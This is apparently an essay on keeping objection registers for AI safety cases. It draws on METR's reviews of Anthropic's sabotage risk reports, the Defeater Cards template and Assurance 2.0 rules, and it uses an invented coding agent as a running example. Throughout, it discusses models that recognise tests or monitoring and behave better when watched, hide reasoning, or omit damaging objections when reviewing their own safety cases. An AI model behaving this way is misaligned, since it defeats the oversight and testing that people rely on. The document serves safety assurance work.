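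Time is another difficulty. DeepMind meant its case to cover the model's immediate successors for four months. If the reviewers had started on the day the case came out, they would have finished their single round with one month of that period left. A company could get a counter-case faster from its own staff, much as OpenAI plans to do with its dissent reports, but colleagues are less independent.

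### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had much of the access that DeepMind's reviewers lacked. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that there was very little risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that led to a catastrophe. Anthropic published it with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR spent about ten weeks reading unredacted drafts and questioning Anthropic. Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning while still acting on them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

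An earlier draft of the review contained 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version contained 9 and 3. Some of those 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 no longer appeared, and a reader of the published review cannot tell which. The main remaining disagreement was over whether Claude Opus 4 might reason about misaligned aims "instinctually", without writing anything down. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was low, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

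The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, left a better record. Anthropic shared its report on 11 February, received a draft review two weeks later, and sent back a revised report on 3 March. METR published separate reviews of the original and the revision and recommended that readers use the review of the original. An appendix lists what the revision resolved: two significant issues, six minor ones, and one that private correspondence had already settled. For example, after the revision METR dropped its complaint that Anthropic's main argument about how dangerous goals might arise dealt mostly with reinforcement learning, when earlier stages of training could also produce them.

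METR also left several issues in the first review after private correspondence had resolved them, and labeled them as resolved that way. Readers can see that each objection existed but often cannot check the answer. In one private answer, Anthropic disclosed that its test of covert sabotage had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's skill at sabotage but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed faults in Anthropic's other experiments. A register would need a new entry for those possible faults, even as Anthropic revised the entry on sabotage skill.

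Two major disagreements remained. METR thought the model might recognise Anthropic's alignment tests as artificial, and it pointed to some low-severity misbehaviour that the tests had missed. It also found little evidence of limits on what the model could do on its own. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

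In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger that AI might automate research and development. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed that the risk was very low based on later evidence, including results from its own evaluations. One of its complaints was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make, omitted this complaint but retained an objection to the argument itself, that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

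Reviewers who get more access may have to leave more out of what they publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wanted to be publicly accountable without publishing information that could help malicious actors or competitors. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe what was missing, so outsiders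 know about the disagreement but have to take much of its basis on trust.

In all of these reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about catastrophic risk but disputed some of the support for it. A decision-maker who recorded only the agreement would lose most of what the reviewers found. This would include the objection about test recognition, which METR raised as a significant issue in October 2025 and made part of a major disagreement in March 2026. In August, Anthropic included it among the limitations of its own report.

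It came up again in November in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the web forum LessWrong about a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had used tools that read a model's internal states to look for signs that the model thought it was being tested and let this affect a real choice. It found strong signs in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objected that Anthropic had offered almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. That is very close to the objection facing the invented coding agent, and Anthropic got it for free. Each new model brings a new report, so a company needs a register that carries open objections over from one model to the next.

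Someone also has to ask for an outside review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the authority to request a review of the August report but had not done so, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

### Objections from language models

A language model can produce objections far faster than any review team. In an early, more modest experiment in 2024, Shahandashti and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, 22 questions about a notation for writing down defeaters. One question required the model to make up a claim and a defeater for it. Two experts rated the answers from 1 for correct to 5 for incorrect, and the average was 1.40. The model could clearly answer questions about the notation, but the researchers left the search for defeaters in actual safety cases to a later phase, with an expert checking the results. The study is now mostly of historical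 interest because today's models are much more capable and it never measured whether a model could find an objection that mattered.

AI companies have begun using models as critics of real safety arguments. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. Claude knows a lot about how language models fail, but it is also the subject of the assessment. If a model had hidden aims, it would have a reason to leave out the most damaging objection. METR had a related worry about Anthropic's use of AI to scan training environments for incentives to seek power, and recommended using several different models for such important reviews, ideally with people checking the results.

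That scan also failed to run on 4% of the environments, and Anthropic had people do a basic check of the ones it missed. A company that uses models to search a safety case should likewise record which parts the models did not examine. An objection from a model can be judged on its merits. But if a model finds no objection to a claim, that is weak evidence for the claim unless the company has measured how often the model finds known flaws.

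Objections that are easy to generate can overwhelm the people who have to read them. Suppose a safety case has 60 boxes and three models each write ten objections to every box, making 1,800. At ten minutes each, one person would need 300 hours, or about eight working weeks, to read them. Suppose also that 36 of the objections matter, and that a competent but hurried reader recognises 80% of those and correctly dismisses 95% of the rest. The reader would pass on about 29 good objections mixed with 88 poor ones, and would wrongly dismiss seven. Wrongly dismissing those seven would be worse than never recording them, because the register would show that someone had looked at them and found nothing.

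A company can reduce the number of objections models raise by asking them to identify the box each objection challenges, give a reason specific to this system, and propose a check that could show the objection to be wrong. Models can carry out the simpler checks themselves, such as comparing version numbers. The company can hold models' objections in a separate queue until a person adopts them, while objections from staff and outside reviewers go straight into the register.

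The company can also measure how well its readers are coping with the queue of objections. Barrett and colleagues propose giving decision-makers a plausible but logically flawed piece of machine output to see whether they catch the flaw. The company can do the reverse by planting, say, 20 objections known to be sound and counting how many the readers keep. If they keep only 12, the queue is too long or the readers are too rushed.

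### Staff objections and vague unease

Employees often notice a problem before they can explain it, as the expert testers of GPT-4o did. Barrett and colleagues suggest recording this unease and using it to prompt a more directed search, perhaps for an unexamined assumption or an awkward fact that someone glossed over. Unease that remains after the search becomes a defeater; otherwise, the record includes how it was resolved.

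Logging an unease takes a minute or two, and several people may be uneasy about the same thing without knowing that others are too. Suppose an engineer at the invented company writes only that the agent's overnight work bothers her. Someone can ask which nights she had in mind and look at those logs. They might find that the agent was just working on older code, or that it took more shortcuts when nobody was there to reply. The second finding would be evidence about the objection that the company has yet to investigate. If the form had required a precise claim with supporting evidence, she probably wouldn't have filled it in.

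Staff doubts can also disappear after somebody has written them down. While assessing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed 16 employees on whether better tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three thought this likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with these five, all of them changed their answers, and the risk report gave the result as 0 out of 16. METR thought this wording somewhat overstated the result, and that the follow-up might have put pressure on the employees. The five employees may well have misread the question or heard a good argument, but a reader of the risk report alone would not have known that nearly a third of the group had at first disagreed with the conclusion. A register should keep both the original answer and the reason for the change.

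A lack of staff complaints is also hard to interpret. In 2025, METR asked whether anyone had blown the whistle in connection with the pilot report. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report and that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage risk. Employees may have been satisfied, may not have thought of their doubts as noncompliance, or may have been afraid, as people at OceanGate were. METR tried to find out more by interviewing staff who had not seen the company's answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. That person's account was broadly consistent with the answers.

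AI companies have formal channels for staff concerns. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy and protection from retaliation. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns the same year, after journalists revealed that it had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds legal protection for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that develop the most advanced models. The company may not retaliate against such an employee for reporting a concern to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law, or that its activities pose a specific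 and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

This law would probably not protect the uneasy engineer, because assessing risk is not her job and she has no specific danger to report. It probably wouldn't cover many other doubts that belong in a register either, so the company has to extend its own promise against retaliation to the people who raise them. It can accept anonymous entries and have someone outside the engineer's chain of command handle them. Her manager should not be able to close her entry alone, since it may threaten the manager's own deadline.

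### Merging duplicates without losing minority objections

Once all these sources feed one register, many entries will repeat each other. A safe rule is to merge two entries only if they challenge the same part of the case for the same reason and a single reply would settle both. The merged entry keeps the original wording of each objection, and anyone who raised one of them can split it off again.

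Suppose 40 entries about the coding agent raise the worry that it may recognise tests, and an engineer adds that the agent seems more careful whenever the monitoring dashboard is running. Her observation comes from ordinary work and raises a different possibility, that the agent can detect the monitoring. The company might answer the 40 entries by making its tests look like ordinary work to the agent, but that would not answer hers. If someone had merged her entry with the others because they all concern an agent that behaves better when watched, the company would have closed it along with them.

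An objection's priority should depend on how much of the safety case would fail if the objection were right. METR does something like this when it grades an issue as minor, significant or critical according to whether it would change a report's key conclusion. The number of people behind an objection is a poor guide to its priority. Forty versions written by one model amount to roughly one opinion. Several employees who noticed the same thing independently are better evidence, and the entry should mention this, but a lone objector may be the only person who works with the relevant part of the system.

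Grading objections one at a time can hide how they combine. A reviewer may tolerate a flaw in the tests because the monitoring would catch what they miss, and tolerate a gap in the monitoring because the test results are good. If both objections are right, neither reason holds. Whoever sorts the register should therefore look for pairs of objections where each is tolerated because of the safeguard the other questions, and raise the priority of both.

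Low-priority entries stay in the register, each with a reason, the name of the person who set it aside and a review date. From time to time, someone else should reread a random sample of these entries. If they find two important objections in a sample of 50, then 1,000 low-priority entries probably contain around 40, and the company should review all of them before relying on the register.

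## Writing an objection down

The person who has to deal with an entry in the objection register often didn't write it, and may open it months later, when the model has changed and the reviewer has moved to another job. The Nimrod's Hazard H73 was labelled "Open" and "Unclassified", and nobody could tell from those labels what work remained. A good entry lets a newcomer understand the objection, follow what people have done about it, and know what would settle it.

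### What a full entry contains

The record begins with the objection, in the words of whoever raised it. Someone can add a tidier summary, but the original should stay, because a summary may leave out the detail that made the objection worth raising, and whoever writes it may have helped write the safety case.

The next thing to record is the exact part of the case that the objection attacks. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which defines a way of drawing safety arguments as diagrams, warns that people can easily attach a challenge to a valid piece of evidence when they really doubt the inference drawn from it. If somebody attached the objection about the invented coding agent to its test records, a colleague would check the records, find them accurate and close the entry without addressing the worry that the agent recognises tests.

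An entry should record where the objection came from, because the source affects how a reader should treat it. Someone may have seen the fault in a log, a reviewer may have imagined it while reading, or a language model may have produced it on request. The entry should also give the objector's relevant expertise, which it can do without naming them.

The system version needs more than the model's name, because a change to any part of the system can change whether an objection is true. In their example of a fictional robotics company, RobotCorp, Barrett and colleagues defined the system as the model together with the software that runs it, its permissions and the controls around it. If RobotCorp moved from Gemini 2.5 to a later version, the agent would lose its right to merge code until somebody had revalidated the new combination.

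An entry also needs to list the objection's assumptions, since a reply may work by showing that one of them is false. It should then give the severity if the objection is true, regardless of how likely that is. Otherwise, someone who finds the objection far-fetched may grade it as minor, and a decision-maker who later discounts it for being unlikely will count the same doubt twice.

The entry also names one owner, who is responsible for getting the objection investigated by a deadline, though somebody else should judge the result. If the objection is still open at the deadline, it goes to the decision-maker. The entry keeps a dated history of every reply, including the ones that failed, so that nobody offers the same weak answer a year later. Finally, it describes what findings would confirm or refute the objection.

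An engineer with only a vague unease should only have to write the first item. Whoever keeps the register can fill in the version and date, talk to her about the rest, and leave blank anything still unknown.

### Defeater Cards

The most developed template for such an entry comes from *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, June 2026). The researchers, all at Iowa State University, thought that engineers documented defeaters inconsistently and often badly. They searched four databases for work on safety cases and defeaters, followed the citations, and added some papers on documenting and auditing AI systems, for a total of 46 papers. Two researchers coded the papers independently and reconciled their differences. The team then combined the resulting themes with its own experience of building safety cases.

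The outcome was 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, under five themes. Several concern where the defeater came from and whether an outsider could audit the process. Others cover the reasons for taking it seriously and the conditions in which it applies, or the quality of any remedy. The last two require a record of the challenges and replies, and of how the status changed from one review to the next. Gohar and colleagues arranged the criteria on a card under six questions:

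- What part of the case does the defeater challenge, what is the problem, and how did it come to light?
- Why does it matter, on what assumptions, and how severely?
- Who found it, with what expertise or which automated tools?
- When does the problem appear, how often, and at what stage of the system's life?
- Where does it apply, meaning which component and which operating conditions?
- How will the developer monitor or fix it, how reliable is the fix, and what risk remains?

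One of their two worked cards concerns a drone that must avoid other aircraft while flying beyond its pilot's sight. The safety case assumed that several kinds of sensor would back one another up. According to the card, badly calibrated sensors can reinforce a shared error, so that the drone switches between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. This happened in 15 of 100 test missions. The card also records that the proposed fix is unavailable on some airframes and that some risk of missing an aircraft remains. A note that said only "sensor fusion may be unreliable" would have left out these details.

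The same card shows that a completed form can still have flaws. The fix keeps the camera from pointing too near the sun, which would do little about radar clutter, one of the causes the card describes. The severity entry counts delays of more than 1.5 seconds as violations of a two-second limit, but a delay of 1.6 seconds would be within that limit. The headings do put the cause, the fix and the figures close enough together for a reader to notice these problems.

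There is little evidence for the cards so far. The other worked example is a circuit made of DNA, and the team has released twelve more cards covering seven systems, but it leaves user studies to future work. The examples show that people who know the method can fill in a card for very different systems, but they can't show that engineers resolve more objections with cards than with a spreadsheet. Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", where a developer makes a case look well tested by documenting plenty of harmless defeaters and leaving out or misclassifying the awkward ones, and a neat card might make this easier.

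For use in an objection register, the card needs added fields for an owner, a deadline and the finding that would settle the objection. Its version number refers to the defeater, so the system version needs a separate line. The history of replies has to share space with the rationale and the comments, and neither worked card contains any replies. The cards probably help most by forcing people to be specific. The researchers found that several defeaters in the literature amounted to "Unless it doesn't work", and people have to think harder to say when, where and how often that happens.

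### Five statuses

Gohar and colleagues suggest marking each card as open, mitigated or residual. "Open" then covers an objection that nobody has read, one that a team has studied for a month without result, and one that has turned out to be correct. Each calls for a different action, so a register should separate them:

- **Not examined:** nobody has investigated the objection, though somebody may have replied to it.
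- **Examined without an answer:** people have investigated, and their findings neither refute the objection nor confirm it.
- **Answered:** someone has refuted the objection, or a change to the case or the system has removed it.
- **Upheld:** the objection is right, and nobody has yet fixed the problem or accepted the risk.
- **Accepted as residual doubt:** the people responsible have left the objection standing and explained in writing why the risk is tolerable.

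An upheld objection is still open after the investigation has finished. A tracking system that closes a ticket when the assigned work is done can easily close the objection by mistake.

Existing methods are mostly designed for investigations that reach a verdict. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) has the team gather evidence until it can either refute a defeater or sustain it. If the defeater is sustained, the team must change the argument or the system. For AI systems, an investigation may well end without a verdict, as the invented trial with novices did. Without a status for that result, someone under pressure will probably record it as "answered".

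An entry marked "answered" should record whether the objection was wrong about the system as it stood or led the developer to change something. In the second case, the objection was right about the old version and could become right again if someone undoes the change. Bloomfield and colleagues let users mark such a defeater as "addressed" and keep it in the case as a comment. They point out that later readers may struggle to follow it because the argument it attacked no longer exists, so they recommend adding an explanation of the original problem and how the developers solved it.

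Accepting an objection as a residual doubt requires the most documentation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* calls for someone to assess the risk, communicate it and accept it. It also suggests that reviewers estimate the risk themselves before reading the developer's figure, so that the figure doesn't sway them. The entry should therefore name the person who estimated the risk and the person who accepted it, and the objection's owner should not be able to choose this status alone.

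### In the diagram or in a separate log

The software for Assurance 2.0 draws a defeater as an oval, the same shape as a claim, but in red. It can point at any part of the argument, and Bloomfield and colleagues recommend placing it to one side, with its own investigation beneath it. Readers can quickly see which parts people have disputed. Once someone refutes the defeater, it no longer affects the assessment, but it can remain on the diagram for later readers who have the same doubt.

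In version 3 of the Goal Structuring Notation, a challenge is a special arrow from a counterclaim or counter-evidence to the box it disputes, or to the line between two boxes. Pointing the arrow at a line suits an undercutting defeater, such as the objection to the coding agent. If several claims jointly support a conclusion, an objector can't challenge their lines individually. The author has to add a box describing the reasoning and point the arrow at that.

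A cross marks whatever a challenge has defeated. In the process that SCSC uses as an illustration, a claim gets a cross as soon as somebody draws a challenge to it, and loses the cross if the challenge is itself defeated. SCSC also allows for a process in which the challenge only raises a doubt that people still have to resolve. A reader who does not know which process a company follows cannot tell a proven flaw from an unresolved question.

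The alternative is to keep objections in a separate log. Bloomfield and Rushby's manifesto for their method, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), compares the record of defeaters to the hazard log that safety engineers already keep, and treats the record as an essential part of the case. In their templates for autonomous vehicles and drones, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) both drew defeaters into the argument diagram and listed them in tables with possible solutions.

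Using both a diagram and a log seems right for an AI developer too. Gohar and colleagues note that a case quickly becomes unwieldy if engineers put all the detail about defeaters in it, while a log alone doesn't show how an objection bears on the argument. The diagram can carry a red mark with an entry number, and the log can hold everything else. The main danger is that the two will stop matching, so the software should set each mark's colour from the status in the log.

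### The RobotCorp table

Barrett and colleagues published a rare example of a full list of objections to a safety case for a coding agent. RobotCorp makes robots that work alongside people, and its agent would be based on Gemini 2.5. The table has 18 rows. One part of the case, the "inability" branch, borrows DeepMind's argument that the model cannot scheme well enough to do severe harm. The "control" branches argue that RobotCorp's own safeguards would prevent harm anyway. These six rows are paraphrased except for the last two columns, which keep the original wording, in one case shortened:

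| Branch | Objection | Status | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The case treated oversight of an AI like oversight of a person, without evidence | "Superseded" | "Low at the case level" |
| Control | The AI may act faster than its overseers can respond, however stealthy it is | "Acknowledged, unresolved" | "High" |
| Inability | The argument leaves out harm that needs no stealth | "Addressed, unresolved" | "Moderate" |
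| Inability | A model that knows its situation could recognise a test and adjust its behaviour | "Open" | "High for the inability branch, inapplicable to the control branches" |
| Whole case | Nobody has derived the target of one in 10,000 in the top claim | "Open" | "Moderate" |
| Whole case | Using the agent may change how employees behave in unforeseeable ways | "Open" | "High, but cannot be solved with more evidence/better arguments" |

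Only the superseded objection is resolved. The other 17 rows are unresolved in some form, but Barrett and colleagues say this should not count as evidence that the case will fail, since each row points to work still to do. They built the case in a twelve-week exercise and call it immature, so readers should not expect its register to be as polished as a real one.

Still, a company that copied the format would soon have trouble with it. The 18 rows use seven wordings for the status, and it is unclear how "Acknowledged, unresolved" differs from "Open, acknowledged", or how a defeater can be both addressed and unresolved. The rows do not show which objections somebody has investigated and which were only raised in a brainstorming session. The severity column also mixes in other information, such as the remark in the last row above about whether the problem has a solution. The rows have no source,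 date, owner, deadline or history of replies, and they do not describe what would settle each objection.

The row about recognising tests is nearly the same objection as the one to the invented coding agent, and its severity depends on which branch supports the case. If RobotCorp relies on its safeguards, it matters less that the model might have behaved well only because it recognised a test. But "inapplicable" seems too strong, because RobotCorp will have to test the safeguards as well, and a model that recognises those tests might hold back the behaviour the safeguards are supposed to catch. Barrett and colleagues plan to delete the inability branch from a later version. Before deleting part of a case, a company should check whether the objections attached to it apply elsewhere.

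### How much of the argument a decision-maker should see

Assurance specialists disagree about whether the safety case read by the people who approve a system should contain only the finished argument or also include the objections and replies.

Those who favour brief records worry that a board member with only an afternoon to read the case may lose the main argument among dozens of side disputes. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one response, which is to move the reasons for trusting each step into a second argument, linked to the first at marked points, so that most readers can follow the main argument and others can look up the detail. A long list of defeated objections may also make a sound case look shaky, or make a weak one look as if it has survived hard examination.

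People on the other side distrust arguments that read too smoothly. Barrett and colleagues warn about pathological coherence and want decision-makers to be able to raise plausible objections themselves and predict how the case would change if a piece of evidence weakened. That is difficult for someone who has seen only one side of the argument. Gohar and colleagues add that rejected arguments can be as informative as accepted ones. For example, the senior officials who approved the Challenger launch never heard the rejected argument that Thiokol's engineers had made against launching.

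Part of the dispute is about whether resolving an objection should add confidence in the argument. On one view, which *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* calls deductive, it only restores the confidence people had before the objection was raised, so a reader who never hears of the objection loses nothing. On the other view, finding and overcoming a serious objection justifies some extra confidence, and a reader has to see the exchange to judge how much. Both views assume that the objection really has been resolved, and anyone who reads only the brief has to trust someone else's judgement on that.

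SCSC lets practitioners either keep the exchange in the final diagram or store it elsewhere. But the argument for leaving out open objections and residual doubts is weak. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, require developers to have identified the doubts and to be confident that none would change the decision, though not to eliminate every doubt. The person making the decision can hardly share that confidence without having seen the doubts.

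Which answered objections to show a board is harder to decide. The board should see any that would defeat the top claim if the answer were wrong, along with the answer and whether the objector accepts it. It does not need to see minor ones, such as a question about a version number that someone quickly checked. Barrett and colleagues offer a helpful test for the rest, in which the decision-maker records how well they understand each item and whether the decision depends on that understanding. If they don't understand an item and the decision depends on it, they need more explanation, a stated reason for trusting someone else's understanding, or a delay. Independent reviewers should have the whole register, since checking the answers is their job.

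### The entry for the invented coding agent

Suppose a few teams at the company are already using the agent in a trial, and management will decide in January whether to extend it to everyone. A full entry for the reviewer's objection, with invented details, might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Objection, as written | "The agent may recognise our tests and behave better in them than at work. I can't tell from the test records whether this is happening." |
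| Part of the case challenged | The reasoning step from "the agent behaved well in tests" to "the agent will behave well at work". The reviewer does not dispute the test records. |
| Source | A reviewer with experience of testing models, while reading the case. No incident prompted it. |
| System version | Model version 4, with the permissions and monitoring in force on 2 November 2026 |
| Assumptions | The agent can detect some difference between tests and work, such as made-up file names. It has some bad habit that it would restrain in a test. |
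| Severity if true | High. The tests are the main evidence for the top claim, and nobody has measured how much the monitoring catches. |
| Status | Not examined |
| Owner | The head of evaluation, who did not write the safety case |
| Deadline | 11 January 2027, one week before the decision |
| What would answer it | People read 3,000 tasks, picked at random from the trial after the agent has finished them, and find no forbidden action. |
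| What would uphold it | Forbidden actions are clearly more common in those tasks than in the tests, or the agent's reasoning shows it behaving better because it suspects a test. |
| Known gap | The sample could easily miss a rare but serious action. |
| Related entry | An engineer's remark that the agent seems more careful when the monitoring dashboard is running. It needs its own answer. |
| History | 16 November: the reviewer raises the objection. 18 November: an author of the case replies that the tests resemble real work. The reviewer answers that nobody has checked whether the agent can tell them apart. Status unchanged. |

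The sample size of 3,000 tasks depends on how much misbehaviour the company can tolerate. Suppose the safety case allows at most one forbidden action in every 1,000 tasks. If the agent's true rate were exactly that, the chance of finding none in 3,000 random tasks would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. A clean sample would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the rate is lower, provided the readers can recognise a forbidden action. An action that happens once in 100,000 tasks would be absent from such a sample about 97% of the time, which is why the entry lists a known gap.

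At five minutes a task, the reading would take 250 hours, so the head of evaluation would need at least four people for about a week and a half. The head of evaluation would learn this in November, while there was still time to ask for them. The company should also write down its criteria before anyone reads the first task. If the criteria are still unwritten a week before the decision and the readers have found two forbidden actions, someone will probably argue that two is close enough to none.

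## Judging whether an objection has been answered

When the invented company's readers have finished their 3,000 tasks, someone has to decide whether the result resolves the reviewer's objection. This can be hard even with criteria written in advance, because a reply can be true without resolving the objection. Identifying the kind of reply helps, because each kind requires proof of something different.

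### Five ways to close an objection

To refute an objection, the developer needs evidence that would probably have looked different if the objection had been right. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a measure for this, log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)], which compares how likely the evidence E would be if the claim C were true with how likely it would be if C were false. If the two are about equal, the measure is near zero and the evidence does not help, however much of it there is. The invented agent's test record has this weakness, because an agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test would produce as clean a record as one that always behaves well.

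A useful reply to an objection disputes a particular part of the reasoning behind it. If the objector says that a claim is false and the developer merely replies that it is true, the developer has contradicted the objector without refuting the objection.

If the objection is right, the developer can repair the system, and must then show that the repair removes the problem in the version people will use. One possible repair is a runtime monitor, a program that watches the system as it runs and catches the dangerous condition. The developer then needs evidence that the monitor works, because the original fault remains.

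Another option is to narrow the claim. DeepMind's top claim covered every way a misaligned model might cause severe harm, while its argument dealt only with scheming in one internal setting. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends either stating that limit in the claim or adding arguments about the other routes to harm. One defeater was that commercial pressure might lead a developer to weaken its oversight. The reviewers suggested answering it by limiting the claim to an environment with specific oversight mechanisms, so that the safety case would not apply without them. A developer who narrows a claim has to show that it still covers every way the company plans to use the system.

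New evidence can also answer an objection if it bears on the exact point in dispute. *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs of a structure. Suppose tests show that the tool finds as many cracks as experts do in the same photographs, and the developer wants to claim that it is as good as an expert inspecting the structure in person. The objection is that experts may find more cracks on site than in photographs. Having experts inspect some structures both ways and comparing the results would probably answer it, but testing the tool on ten thousand more photographs would not, because that wouldn't show what experts find on site.

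Finally, the people responsible can accept the objection as a residual doubt without showing that it is wrong. They must then show that the risk is tolerable, given how likely the problem is and how bad it would be.

### How an open objection reaches the top claim

Assurance 2.0 has rules for working out what an objection does to the rest of a safety case. Every claim counts as true, false or unsupported, and the assessor works upwards from the bottom of the diagram:

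1. A claim with nothing beneath it counts as unsupported, unless somebody has designated and justified it as an assumption. A claim that only reports what the evidence measured counts as true if the evidence is there.
2. A claim higher up counts as true if all its subclaims and any side claim are true. Otherwise it is unsupported.
3. An objection affects the claim it points at. If it points at a reasoning step or a piece of evidence, it affects the claim directly above.
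4. Unless the objection counts as false, the affected claim becomes unsupported, whatever else speaks for it. By rule 2, so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top claim.
5. If the objection counts as false, it has failed, and the assessor treats the rest of the case as if it were absent. It can stay on the diagram as commentary.
6. An objection that people have accepted as a residual doubt also counts as false.

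The reviewer objects to the inference from the coding agent's behavior in tests to its behavior at work. The claim that the agent will behave well at work rests directly on that inference, so this claim is unsupported, and so is the top claim.

When the argument for a claim fails, the rules usually classify the claim as unsupported rather than false. Suppose a developer argues that a system is safe because it stays below four red lines, and a test then shows that it has crossed one. The safety claim becomes unsupported, but the system might still be safe for some other reason, such as strict limits on who can use it. Calling the claim false would be denying the antecedent, the fallacy of inferring "not B" from "if A then B" and "not A".

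Rule 6 is the easiest to abuse because accepting an objection as a residual doubt has the same effect on the diagram as refuting it. The top claim can change from unsupported to true even though nobody has learned anything new about the system, and only the written justification shows whether the objection was refuted or accepted. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) also let people manually mark an objection as addressed if they are satisfied that it has failed and explain why, since a full refutation can be tedious to build. That seems fine for a question about a version number, but risky for an objection that would defeat the top claim.

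### The light-bulb example

Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the rules with a small example. An electrician has installed a new light, and the top claim is that the light is OK. Three subclaims support it by stating that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are each OK. A side claim adds that nothing else needs considering. If there is good evidence for all of these, the top claim is true.

Someone then objects to the side claim, arguing that the three subclaims are not enough because a part might work now and fail soon. The objector gives three possible reasons, one each for the bulb, the switch and the wiring, and any one of them would prove the objection.

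The electrician replies about the bulb. Only long-life bulbs are allowed in this installation, which means either an LED or a bulb with a label promising 10,000 hours, and the evidence shows that this one is an LED. "The bulb has a long life" is what Bloomfield and colleagues call an exact defeater, a claim that is precisely the negation of the one it attacks. If an exact defeater is true, its target is false. The values then work out as follows:

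| Claim | Value | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The bulb has a long life | True | The evidence shows an LED |
| The bulb works now but will soon wear out | False | The claim above is its exact negation |
| The switch works now but will soon fail | Unsupported | Nobody has investigated |
| The wiring works now but will soon fail | Unsupported | Nobody has investigated |
| The objection: the three subclaims are not enough | Unsupported | None of its three reasons is true, but two are unsettled |
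| The side claim: nothing else needs considering | Unsupported | An open objection points at it |
| The light is OK | Unsupported | Its side claim is unsupported |

The electrician's reply was correct but made no difference to the top claim. The work showed that future failure is a real concern, so the remedy is to change the case. A revised top claim might say that the light works now and should keep working for a stated time under a stated pattern of use, with separate branches of the argument for the present and the future. The electrician can then mark the objection as addressed. Bloomfield and colleagues add that in practice a developer would concede at once that the light might fail soon and revise the case directly.

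Under these rules, disproving every reason given for an objection is not enough to refute it. Suppose the electrician also proved that the switch and the wiring would last. The objection would still count as unsupported rather than refuted, because a step in which any one reason is enough can make the claim above it true but never false. The light might fail in some fourth way, so the electrician would also have to argue that no other cause matters.

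### Grading a residual doubt

Since an accepted doubt no longer affects the diagram, somebody has to check that it is small enough to accept. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, use four grades, all defined by a threshold of concern:

- Significant: a single doubt of this kind poses a risk above the threshold. Nobody may accept it as residual, and the developer has to eliminate or mitigate it.
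- Minor: a single doubt is below the threshold, but many of them together might exceed it.
- Manageable: a group of minor doubts is small enough, in number and combined severity, to stay below the threshold.
- Negligible: even many similar doubts together stay below the threshold.

Static analysis, in which a tool checks software without running it, can leave both minor and negligible doubts. The tool may be unable to settle some possible faults, so people have to review them and may make mistakes. Each of these cases is a minor doubt, because ten might be acceptable but 100 might not. Warnings about coding style might be negligible in any number. By the final assessment, only negligible doubts and manageable groups of minor ones should remain.

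Each grade needs a justification. For every doubt, the developer has to show that the chance that treating it as residual was a mistake, combined with the worst that could follow, is below the threshold. The Ministry of Defence's team graded the Nimrod's Hazard H73 "Tolerable" without a realistic basis.

Judging this is easier for machines with a long record, because engineers can look up how often sensors fail. Even so, Bloomfield and Rushby admit that the possible consequences of some doubts seem very hard to work out, and for now they recommend relying on expert judgement. Nobody has comparable records of how often a new AI model hides bad behaviour, so a careful grader will often have to call objections about hidden behaviour significant until there is better evidence.

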